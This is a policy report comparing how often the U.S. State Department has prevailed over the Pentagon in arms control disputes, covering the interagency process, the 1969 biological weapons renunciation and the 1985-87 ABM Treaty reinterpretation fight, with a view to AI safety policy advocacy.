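# How often the State Department has prevailed over the Pentagon on arms control, and what that suggests for AI safety policy

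## Who decides American arms control policy, and how to tell who won

Arms control limits how many weapons a country may hold, which kinds it may build, and where and how it may use them. A country can accept these limits by treaty or set them itself. In the United States, several departments argue over each proposed limit, and the president decides. The State Department negotiates with other governments and has often favoured the limit. The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration has styled the Department of War since September 2025, holds the weapons and has often wanted to keep them. This report covers seven disputes between 1969 and late 2026 to see whether that description holds: biological weapons, missile defence, nuclear testing, the landmine treaty, landmine policy in the years after it, cluster munitions and military AI. The answer matters to advocates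 of AI safety because many of them would need some part of the government to argue their case against the Pentagon, and the State Department is the obvious candidate.

Neither side is a single office, and a good deal of confusion about who won comes from treating them as if they were.

### The arms control offices

For most of the Cold War, the government's chief advocate of arms control was an agency outside the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created in 1961. ACDA did research for arms control policy and, according to the National Archives' *Records of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, prepared for and managed American participation in international negotiations.

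Thomas Graham, a former general counsel of ACDA, explained to a Senate subcommittee why the agency had been separate from State. In *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, Graham (2008) argued that State's main job is to keep up good relations with other countries, and that arms control often interferes with that. When an official wants to accuse Russia of breaking a treaty or press Pakistan about proliferation, the State bureau responsible for that country will often object, and usually win. An agency director with direct access to the president would at least get a hearing. Graham's best example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By his account, ACDA argued for it almost alone, against strong opposition from State, which wanted a nuclear force shared with the NATO allies. Graham was arguing for the agency's revival, so his account of its role deserves some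 skepticism. Still, the example suggests that State has not always favored restraint.

When the Clinton administration considered abolishing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1993, Graham recalled, only the State Department wanted to do so. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Energy wanted to keep and strengthen the agency, while the Joint Chiefs' office, the CIA and the White House stayed neutral. Graham gives no motive for the Pentagon's support, but a small agency may have looked like an easier opponent than a cabinet department with the same responsibilities. Conservatives had earlier taken a similar view. The Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control* recommended moving some of State's arms control work into ACDA to reduce State's influence.

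Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, decided that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) would merge into the State Department. He regarded ACDA as a leftover of the Cold War, according to ADST's *ACDA USIA Merger into State* (2016), an account from an oral-history archive of American diplomats. He also had leverage because the administration needed his committee to act on the Chemical Weapons Convention by early 1997. Congress passed the merger in 1998, and the agency's 250 employees joined State on 1 April 1999, as Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999) reported.

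ACDA's negotiators tried to save its independence inside the new structure. A new under secretary of state for arms control would attend White House meetings on the subject and could send the president memoranda through the secretary of state, who had to forward them but could add comments. Graham quotes the 1998 presidential directive as saying that the under secretary "shall be invited" to those meetings. The summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Decision Directives* also includes the phrase "at the discretion of the President", and on that reading the under secretary's access depended on each president's interest in arms control. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, had warned when Clinton announced the merger that presidents would see fewer arms control options.

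State has since rearranged these offices four times between the late 1990s and 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, and then once more. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told senators that the July 2025 reorganisation had joined an arms control bureau and a nonproliferation bureau that were "often at odds with each other". A new Bureau of Emerging Threats under him handles AI. He described its work there as promoting American AI security abroad and punishing adversaries who misuse AI systems, and did not mention limits on American systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the changes could raise the under secretary's standing within the department, but saw open questions about money and staff.

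### Three voices in the Pentagon

The secretary of defense and the civilian appointees under him set the Defense Department's policy and cast its vote in White House committees. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services plus a chairman and vice chairman, advise the president and testify to Congress. The services buy the weapons and train people to use them, and they lose that investment when a treaty takes a weapon away.

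The White House has treated the Pentagon's civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs as separate parties. It addressed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-30* (1994), on nuclear posture and arms control, separately to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, just as it did to the secretary of state and the director of ACDA. A report that "the Pentagon objects" can therefore mean several things. The Army may want to keep a weapon that the secretary of defense would give up, or the Chiefs may accept a treaty that the civilian appointees dislike. In either case, the diplomats have a potential ally in the Pentagon.

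### The path of a proposal

Departments argue in a hierarchy of committees run by the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Christopher Ford, who held senior posts at the NSC and at State in the first Trump administration, describes the usual hierarchy in *Whither the U.S. Nuclear Policy Process?* (Ford, 2025). On his first day back in office, President Trump set out the upper tiers of his own version and their voting rules in *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (Trump, 2025).

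| Level | Who attends | Who chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Deputy assistant secretaries | A director on the NSC staff |
| Policy coordination committee | Assistant secretaries | NSC staff, usually a senior director |
| Deputies Committee | Deputy secretaries; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without a vote | The principal deputy national security adviser |
| Principals Committee | Cabinet secretaries; the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without a vote | The national security adviser |
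| National Security Council | The president, vice president and cabinet members; the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without a vote | The president |

Suppose the arms control bureau wants the country to give up a type of mine. It drafts a paper, the NSC staff convene a working group, and the other departments send comments. The matter can end at a low level if everyone agrees, and otherwise it goes to a higher one. Under the 2025 rules, the Principals Committee reaches consensus when every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains, and one formal objection from a voting member sends the question to the full NSC. The secretary of state and the secretary of defense can therefore each force a dispute up to the president, but neither can kill a proposal in the committee. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs can only advise, so he needs the secretary of defense to turn his objection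 into a vote. The rules also list no under secretary of state among the regular attendees of the top three bodies, so little remains of the seat that ACDA's negotiators bargained for.

In *Memo for Lynn Davis et al. re*, dated 13 October 1995, Robert Bell, who ran defence policy and arms control on the NSC staff, circulated three draft papers for a package on the nuclear test ban (Bell, 1995). They went to Lynn Davis at State, Ashton Carter at Defense, Charles Curtis at Energy, Wesley Clark for the Joint Chiefs and John Holum at ACDA, so the diplomats and the Pentagon each had two people on the list. Bell had already worked the departments' comments into the drafts. Two of the papers would go to Davis that afternoon so that she could share them with the Russian negotiator, Georgy Mamedov, in London that Sunday, and anyone with a last objection had to raise it immediately. The third paper,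 on ground rules for scientific cooperation with Russia, served as interim guidance within the government. It made Energy the lead agency and assigned a joint task force from Energy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense to vet specific proposals. Bell wanted the task force's report by 17 November and had asked a colleague to draft a presidential directive formalising the rules.

Once the president has decided, American negotiators work from instructions cleared by the same departments, and if a foreign government asks for a serious change, the question goes back to Washington. A signed treaty then goes to the Senate, where the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The Foreign Relations Committee normally has to act first, which allowed Helms to delay the chemical weapons treaty while he demanded concessions. A president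 can avoid this process by using his own authority to announce a limit or by joining a non-binding declaration, but the next president can drop either one just as easily.

### The process since 2025

Several former officials doubt that the ladder of interagency meetings still works. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in May that the White House would halve an NSC staff of 350 and move many of its powers to State and Defense. Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), relaying a CNN investigation, reports instead that a staff of about 200 was cut by more than half. Ford had heard from insiders that the NSC staff needed written permission to hold even an assistant-secretary meeting, and that such meetings had become rare. Curlee, a former NSC official, considers the coordination system broken (*The Purge*, 2026), and Campbell calls it dormant (*The “Anti-Strategic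 President” Needs to Revive a Policy Process to Resolve Iran*, 2026).

Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, a post he now holds permanently according to Curtis (2026), in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*. In principle, this gives the State Department an extraordinary advantage, because its head sets the Principals Committee's agenda and decides who attends. But Ford saw no sign that it had put the department in charge. The military did not gain either; according to CNN, the White House excluded military planners from discussions before the Iran war. Rubio describes a working system. He told reporters in October 2026 that the NSC constantly brings officials together for planning that can run five or ten years ahead, according to IANS's *US planning security strategy 10 years ahead*. But he was talking about senior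 meetings, and the critics' most specific complaint is about the lower-level committees, where arms control specialists would normally give their views. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether the State Department lost a recent dispute or the agencies never debated the question.

### What each side can use

The State Department's main advantage is its role in drafting agreements. Its procedures require other departments to get its authorisation before they negotiate or conclude an international agreement, and its officials usually write the first draft and know which concessions other governments will accept. Deadlines also help the diplomats, as when Davis's Sunday meeting in London left the other departments a few hours to object.

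The military's advantages are harder to match. Officers can tell a president what a weapon does in battle and how many soldiers might die without it, and few people at State can check the estimate. The Pentagon also decides how fast to look for a substitute for a weapon, and it destroys the stockpiles. The Joint Chiefs testify to Congress, and at confirmation hearings senators routinely ask senior officers to promise to give their personal views, even where those differ from the administration's. A treaty can lose only 33 votes in the Senate, so it is in serious trouble if the Chiefs speak against it.

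Presidents have responded by offering safeguards in return for the Chiefs' support. Safeguards are military programmes that the United States commits to unilaterally alongside a treaty. In August 1995, Bill Clinton wrote to Boris Yeltsin that he would back a test ban that permitted no nuclear yield. In the same letter he announced safeguards, including a programme to maintain the existing warheads.

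Delay also favours whoever prefers current policy. It keeps a weapon in the arsenal while departments argue about a proposed ban, and it protects treaties that already bind the country.

### Geneva and the consensus rule

In forums that decide by consensus, American instructions to negotiators matter more than a single vote would, because one country can block a proposal. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meet in Geneva and decide this way. The CCW, concluded in 1980, is a framework treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 states parties, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes a few countries using the consensus rule at the 2021 review conference to stop progress on incendiary and autonomous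 weapons.

The consensus rule is partly habit. Disarmament Insight (2011) found nothing in the rules of procedure for a CCW review conference on whether a decision needs consensus or a majority. UNODA (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, describes the same preference for consensus across UN disarmament talks, whatever each body's formal rules.

The effect was visible in late 2026. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, by the Red Cross's count. The following month, the CCW review conference could agree only to spend two years developing an instrument whose legal force is undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The United States was among the opponents of a binding mandate. Governments that lose patience with the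 CCW can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions, but that treaty would not bind countries that refuse to join.

### Scoring a dispute

Asking who won runs several questions together. Each of the seven cases gets three answers:

- Did the president or the administration adopt the restraint position, meaning the option in the dispute that would have limited the weapon or its use the most?
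- Did the United States join the agreement? For a treaty that takes ratification as well as signature; for a non-binding declaration, endorsement is enough.
- Does the restraint still hold in late 2026, whether or not a treaty requires it?

The answers often differ from one another. A president can adopt a limit and fail to get the treaty through the Senate, yet the country may still observe the limit. The country can also ratify a treaty and leave it thirty years later. Some answers will be "in part", typically where a president accepts a ban but exempts the one use the military cared about most.

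The three questions are useful only if the two departments really disagreed. If they wanted the same thing, the case can't show which one prevails. The best evidence of disagreement is what each side wrote or argued before the decision. Later statements are weak evidence, because diplomats defend the government's policy abroad whether or not they argued for it at home. Even a clear yes to the first of the three questions shows only that the president's choice matched the diplomats' preference. He may have made that choice to save money or to please an ally.

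### Disputes that nobody sees

The known cases are a poor sample of the arguments between the two departments, partly because the committee system passes upward the questions on which somebody refused to yield. Leaks skew the sample further, because an official who is losing may hope that publicity will change the result, while one who is winning has little reason to call a reporter. Memoirs also favour fights that make a good story.

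Bell's memorandum is typical of the rest of the record. It shows five offices exchanging comments on a text, with no sign of a quarrel. It was also secret, and the Clinton library released it under a declassification order from December 2009, at least fourteen years after the event. ACDA's papers are hard to search because the agency kept no central files and each office held its own.

These gaps bias the count in both directions. The visible record may understate diplomats' influence because it misses limits they got accepted at working-group meetings. It also leaves out proposals they never made because they expected the Pentagon to refuse, which makes them look more successful than they were. Nobody knows how many such proposals there were, so the success rate in seven well-known disputes cannot be used as the odds for an eighth.

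## Biological weapons in 1969, when the president overruled the Joint Chiefs

In 1969 the United States had a working biological weapons programme, with a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. It held agents meant to kill people, make them ill for a week or two, or ruin crops. On 25 November that year President Richard Nixon gave up the weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep them, while State and ACDA had wanted them gone. This was not a clear win for the diplomats over the Pentagon, because the secretary of defense had also wanted the weapons gone and had asked for the review that led to the decision.

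### Laird's request

Melvin Laird, a former congressman who had run the Pentagon since January, wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on 30 April 1969. He wanted an immediate NSC review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The commentary in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, Air University's annotated collection of the records, suggests some reasons. American troops were using tear gas in Vietnam, an incident at the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had alarmed Congress, and the UN was trying to outlaw such weapons.

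Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he signed National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which gave State, Defense, the CIA, ACDA and the president's science adviser until 5 September to set out the options. Ronald Spiers of the State Department chaired the group that wrote the study. The Pentagon's contribution ran late, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. Laird himself seems to have been keen on the study. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official guide to the papers, quotes a handwritten note in which he reminded a subordinate that he had requested the study and was "most interested in it".

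His main concern was chemical weapons. He thought the country needed nerve gas to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, and that the country was close to losing that capability. In August he endorsed the goals of a Senate amendment that restricted open-air testing of lethal agents, but insisted on the need for a chemical deterrent. He also told his staff to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare", because it lumped together two separate programmes. His reason, he told the NSC in November, was that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones. Giving up biological weapons, which were the hardest to defend in public, gave him a better chance of keeping chemical weapons.

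### What each side wanted

The study offered four choices on biological weapons. The United States could keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, keep only incapacitating weapons, keep only research for both offence and defence, or keep only defensive research. The last was the restraint position, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Tear gas in war |
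|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs | Keep the stocks and the production plant | Keep a larger force for retaliation, with stocks overseas | Keep it |
| Laird | Renounce them; defensive research only | Keep a deterrent; destroy old mustard gas; develop safer munitions | Keep it |
| State | Same as Laird | Support Laird's plan; renounce first use of incapacitating agents | Divided |
| ACDA | Defensive research only | Keep a lethal capability for now | At least forbid its use to help kill enemy troops |
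| Science advisers | Renounce them and destroy the stocks | Keep a deterrent and develop safer munitions | Find an answer to the critics |

Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy argued the Chiefs' case at a meeting of senior officials on 30 October. Asked when the United States might use a biological weapon first, he described an attack on an island. Within two to four days, one American agent would give the people there a high fever lasting a week or more. He acknowledged that some children, old people and invalids would probably die. He also warned that a strict nuclear arms agreement could leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. The Chiefs doubted that defensive research could stand alone, since scientists need a weapon to test a defence against.

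The NSC staff's ten-page digest of the study, which appears in the State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, found no clearly defined military use for lethal biological agents. Nobody could predict how far the agents would spread. They were also a poor means of retaliation, because the victim had to recognize an outbreak as an attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. Nuclear weapons already threatened anyone who might launch a biological attack. Incapacitating agents might help against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, but the staff thought keeping them would still do serious political harm.

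Scientists had reached the same view independently. That summer a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the country renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the findings in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. Wampler adds that the biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague, had given Kissinger studies on the weapons' high risks and limited use. This advice was especially useful to the White House because it addressed the weapons' military value, on which diplomats would normally have had to defer to the Chiefs.

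### The meeting of 18 November

The day before the NSC met, Kissinger told Nixon that only the Chiefs opposed a purely defensive programme, and recommended that he approve one. The White House may already have gone further. In a draft order, reposted as *691117 National Security Decision Memo* (2013), the president decides to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, and the number in the title looks like the date 17 November. The United States had signed but never ratified the protocol, a 1925 treaty that prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

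General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opened with the military's case. He said the biological programme was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that Pine Bluff could begin production in 30 days but would take two or three years to reopen if it closed. The Chiefs therefore wanted to keep the existing stockpile and the option to make more.

After DuBridge questioned the value of biological retaliation, Wheeler said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal defensive research programme. According to the minutes in the Air University collection, he said this before Laird spoke. Nixon did overrule the Chiefs' formal position, but Wheeler, their chairman, had nearly abandoned it by then.

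Laird told the meeting that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce them. William Rogers, the secretary of state, said there was not really much disagreement. Nixon spent little time on the military arguments. He wanted a positive public statement within days. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, which Wampler cites, Nixon afterwards had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this because Johnson lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders. Nixon thought it would give the liberals on his staff something to think about.

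### What the military kept

A week later Kissinger issued the decisions as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35. The United States renounced every method of biological warfare, lethal or not, and limited itself to defensive research. Scientists could still study offensive uses, but only as far as defence required. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The inventory he sent Nixon the following July included 220 pounds of anthrax.

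The chemical half of the order was much more favorable to the Pentagon. The armed forces kept their lethal chemical weapons, including the stockpile in West Germany, for deterrence and retaliation. The United States had already promised not to use lethal chemicals first. Nixon extended that promise to incapacitating chemicals but exempted tear gas and herbicides, the two chemical agents American forces were using. In Vietnam, they sprayed herbicides to destroy crops and remove cover along roads and canals, and they fired tear gas, sometimes alongside artillery, to drive enemy soldiers into the open.

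The main disagreement between the State Department and the Pentagon was over tear gas, and State itself was divided. Its lawyers read the Geneva Protocol as allowing tear gas in war only for humanitarian purposes, which meant situations without lethal weapons. Defense Department lawyers saw no such limit. Spiers reported that State's policy officials disagreed with their own lawyers and thought the United States could ratify the protocol, keep unrestricted use of tear gas and still gain politically. When Vannoy suggested that a humanitarian purpose might include saving American soldiers, Kissinger replied that the term usually referred to the victim.

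ACDA proposed a more practical limit, a ban on using tear gas to help artillery or aircraft kill enemy troops, which it believed commanders could follow. Laird's office and the Chiefs disagreed, and Nixon sided with them. Rogers asked him to ratify the protocol without a reservation. Nixon agreed, but added a statement of understanding to make the exception the Pentagon wanted. "We need tear gas and will use it," he said. Under NSDM 35, State had to write the statement in coordination with Defense.

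### Whose victory

It is hard to call this a State Department victory, because Laird requested the review and his office recommended the defensive programme that Nixon chose. Rogers had not yet considered the issue at the end of October, and on 17 November Spiers advised him to support Laird's position. The Pentagon's civilians were sometimes bolder than the diplomats on chemical weapons. Laird proposed destroying the mustard gas, while Spiers said State would not have brought up the destruction of existing stocks.

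Still, the diplomats also acted independently of Laird, the secretary of defense. Spiers ran the group that framed the options, and by 30 October his staff planned to recommend that Rogers oppose the Chiefs. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the UN, pressed for the Geneva Protocol in a letter to Kissinger and again at the NSC meeting. State also wanted the promise on incapacitating chemicals, which Kissinger expected the Chiefs to resist and was not sure Laird would support. Nixon agreed to both the Protocol and the promise. But the diplomats agreed with Laird on biological weapons, so the case cannot show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

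A smaller dispute that winter comes closer to testing whether Nixon was simply taking Laird's advice. NSDM 35 had not settled whether toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum, counted as chemical or biological weapons. The Chiefs wanted to keep the option of stockpiling them, however the army made them. Laird's office wanted research into making them synthetically, which would have left room to argue that they were chemical weapons. On 20 February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, including synthetic ones, and allowed only defensive research. He went further than either the Chiefs or Laird's office had asked, which suggests that he was not just following Laird. But he gave up very little, because the Chiefs themselves thought only one of the toxins in stock was worth developing.

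### The convention and the end of the tear gas exception

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969. No agency in Washington wanted to accept the draft as it stood, partly because it did not provide for on-site inspections. Nixon's decision meant that the United States would give up much less by joining the treaty. Richard Pedersen of the State Department had pointed out in October that a country that had already limited itself could support the treaty for what it would get from others. In NSDM 35, Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft and asked State and ACDA to prepare recommendations on its details.

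The Soviet Union insisted that a treaty also cover chemical weapons. It dropped the demand in 1971, and that August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins as weapons, but it created no body to carry out inspections.

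The Chiefs had a point about verification. Vannoy had warned that without on-site inspections the United States could not tell whether another country was able to produce the weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly continued its weapons program, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its facilities at Sverdlovsk. Senate investigators found a much smaller American breach in 1975: the CIA had kept its own store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's orders.

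The United States did not complete ratification until 1975 because of a dispute over tear gas. In July 1970 Kissinger advised Nixon to tell the Senate how the administration read the Geneva Protocol, but to keep that reading out of the formal ratification papers to avoid inviting opposition. The Foreign Relations Committee objected anyway and held up first the protocol and then the convention. By late 1974 American troops had left Vietnam, and President Gerald Ford gave way. ACDA's director, Fred Iklé, told the committee that Ford would renounce the first use in war of herbicides, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases, and of tear gas, except in defensive operations to save lives, such as rescuing downed aircrew.

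The Senate approved both treaties unanimously that December, and Ford put his promise into an executive order in April 1975. The military had kept its broad exception for about five and a half years, until after the war it wanted the exception for, and it kept the narrower exception after that. The convention took effect in March 1975 and still binds the United States, although in 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring.

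## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from 1985 to 2002

In 1972 Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union. It restricted defences against nuclear missiles, on the theory that a good defence might tempt its owner to strike first and would push the other side to build more missiles. From 1974 it limited each country to one site with at most 100 interceptors, fixed on land. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty had never banned the tests it wanted for a new missile defence programme. The State Department's own lawyer supplied the legal argument for the Pentagon's position, and the department's leaders went along with it, mostly fighting over when to use it.

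### Two readings of the treaty

Ronald Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", in 1983 to find out whether lasers, orbiting interceptors and other new technology could stop a missile attack. Deploying such a shield would violate the treaty under any interpretation. The dispute was over how much development and testing the treaty allowed.

Slides for a White House meeting that October, released as the CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985), include the clauses at issue. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Article V bars both countries from developing, testing or deploying systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. Agreed Statement D, which accompanies the treaty, covers systems "based on other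 physical principles", such as lasers. If such systems "are created in the future", the two governments are to discuss and agree on specific limits.

On the narrow reading, Article V covers every missile defence component, whatever its technology, and the word "currently" shows that the list in Article II only describes the components of 1972. Statement D adds a restriction on fixed land-based lasers, which Article V does not restrict. On the broad reading, the articles cover only the kinds of interceptors, launchers and radars known in 1972. Anything newer falls under Statement D, under which countries are expected to create such systems and are restricted only in deploying them.

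The NSC staff explained the practical difference to Reagan in a paper printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987).

| For a weapon based on new physical principles | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test on land, at a fixed site on an agreed range | Allowed | Allowed |
| Test in space, at full capability | Banned | Allowed |
| Deployment | Fixed land-based systems only, after further agreement | Any basing, after further agreement |

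Under the narrow reading, engineers had to weaken any device they tested in space so that it clearly could not do the job of an ABM component. They also could not test sensors and weapons together in space as a working system.

### The State Department's lawyer and the compromise of 1985

The broad reading came from the Pentagon. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1986) traced it to a young lawyer consulting for the Defense Department. In *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, Irish quotes Philip Kunsberg, a Pentagon official astonished by "the rather large gap" between the treaty's text and what people attributed to it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, SDI supporters in the administration then asked for an opinion from Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge who was the State Department's legal adviser. Sofaer endorsed the broad reading, arguing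 that American negotiators had asked for a ban on testing space defences and that the Soviets had never agreed to one.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control, thought Sofaer had a point about the history. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records him discussing it with John Rhinelander, the negotiating team's former legal adviser. Nitze said he had found nothing in the record that clearly showed the Soviets had agreed to fixed basing. Rhinelander recalled that lasers were allowed only at the two countries' test ranges. Nitze answered that much had changed since 1972, when nobody was thinking of mirrors in space, and that the treaty did not deal with such questions.

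Nitze's objection to the broad reading was political. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty authorised testing and development of the new systems. The next day Nitze sent him a memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, in which he called the law ambiguous and asked whether the change was worth the trouble. The narrow reading allowed the whole planned programme, even if Congress funded all $26 billion of it over five years. The broad reading would also weaken the American complaint about a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The office of Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, wanted to claim the new freedom immediately, but Nitze recommended assuring Congress and the allies that the programme would stay as planned.

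Reagan met his advisers on 11 October and decided that day. In *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), issued as National Security Decision Directive 192 (NSDD 192), he judged the broad reading "fully justified" but saw no need to use it as long as SDI got enough support. He accepted that not using it would make the research slower and more expensive.

Shultz usually gets the credit for this compromise, but the documents are less clear. The State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* reports that no minutes of the meeting were found, and the NSC staff later told Reagan that he had followed their recommendation. Still, Reagan's order was close to Nitze's advice. The order gave State the programme it wanted and the Pentagon a legal principle it could use later.

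### Weinberger tries again

Weinberger raised the question again in December 1986, and the president's advisers met to discuss it on 3 February 1987. Weinberger hoped to deploy a first layer of defences in 1993 or 1994, with 60 orbiting "garages" of interceptors that could destroy some 2,000 weapons soon after launch. To stay within the narrow reading, the programme had redesigned the upcoming Delta 181 test so that the interceptor would miss its target. Weinberger called this silly. He wanted Reagan to adopt the broad reading at once, perhaps without announcing it.

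Nobody at the meeting defended the narrow reading. Shultz said that Weinberger was right but that the administration had to persuade Congress before acting, and he supported a plan by Sofaer that would take about six months. Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, also favoured the broad reading, once the lawyers had checked some new evidence. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, backed SDI but said the Chiefs did not know enough to choose a deployment for 1993. Shultz also reminded Reagan of the Chiefs' unanimous view that a Soviet departure from the treaty would not benefit the United States.

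A week later, Crowe told the same group that the sooner the programme could move freely, the better, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. One encyclopedia, American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination Star wars the strategic defense initiative*, therefore overstates at least Crowe's position when it describes the Joint Chiefs as united with Democrats behind the treaty's established meaning.

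After Shultz had left for a hearing, Reagan asked why he should go to Congress instead of simply restructuring the programme. Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, replied that Congress could respond to a surprise by cutting SDI's money. Adelman agreed, and Shultz had made the same argument earlier. The meeting then leaked, and the NSC staff concluded that this had made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan to restructure the programme without first preparing Congress and the allies.

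More ambitiously, the State Department also proposed negotiating thresholds with the Soviets for quantities such as laser power and interceptor velocity, below which both countries could test freely. Weinberger did not want to bargain over technical limits, and Adelman called the option a swamp. Shultz refused to discuss it in a group that leaked, so the option closest to traditional arms control was never seriously considered.

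Nitze meanwhile struggled to find out which tests the Pentagon needed. In March the physicist Sidney Drell told him that for about the next decade neither reading would delay the necessary work, because engineers first had to make the interceptor's guidance package far lighter, which they could do in a laboratory. The SDI office said it needed realistic tests in space. But Nitze complained, in a memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that the office refused to discuss the details when he asked which tests it needed and why the broad reading would permit them. In 1985 Reagan had ordered Weinberger to report every quarter on how the narrow reading was limiting SDI, but the NSC staff noted in 1987 that Reagan had never received a report.

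It was unclear whether even the broad reading would allow the tests Weinberger wanted most. His orbiting interceptors were supposed to destroy missiles by hitting them, as interceptors of 1972 might have done. If hitting a missile did not count as a new physical principle, both readings banned the tests. Sofaer raised this problem in February 1987 in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View*. Weinberger was still asking for a legal opinion on it that autumn, in *Requirement for a Legal Opinion on the Place of Kinetic Energy Systems*.

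### Nunn and the power of the purse

Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was conservative on defence and had not ruled out a missile shield. He and three other senators had spent months getting the treaty's secret negotiating record from the administration. In February 1987 he warned Reagan that a sudden change in the treaty's meaning would cause a constitutional confrontation, and in March he published his review of Sofaer's opinion over three days.

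Nunn started with what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972. He found no statement that explicitly supported the broad reading, and several authoritative statements that the treaty banned testing mobile and space-based exotic weapons. Shultz had already conceded to Reagan that Melvin Laird, secretary of defense in 1972, had given senators the narrow reading. Nunn also rejected Sofaer's account of how the two countries had behaved since 1972. He admitted "some ambiguities" about the negotiations but saw credible evidence that the Soviets had accepted a testing ban, the Los Angeles Times reported in *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. Sofaer conceded that his work on the Senate debate had been "incomplete" but stood by his reading of the negotiations.

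Nunn's case was strongest on the Senate debate. The negotiating record was less clear, and a senator writing in The New York Review of Books thought that arguing over it had resolved nothing. Republican Pete Wilson's awkward explanation, which fitted both records, was that American negotiators had failed to get the ban and then told the Senate they had it. Nunn argued that the Senate had consented to the treaty as Nixon's officials explained it, and that no later president could change its meaning alone. This argument did not require him to prove what the Soviets had thought, and it allowed senators to defend the narrow reading to protect their own powers, whatever their views on missile defence.

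The administration had been calling the broad reading the "legally correct interpretation", but by May Sofaer's own claim looked more modest. In the study he gave Congress that month, he wrote that the treaty's language was ambiguous and allowed more than one plausible interpretation (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*).

Nunn and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, put a provision in the defence bill that barred advanced SDI tests in space unless Congress approved them. Republicans filibustered for four months, and the White House threatened a veto. The Senate passed the limit in September by 58 to 38, along party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System*. Republicans had the votes to sustain a veto, but Nunn said that if they did, he would try to cut SDI's budget sharply.

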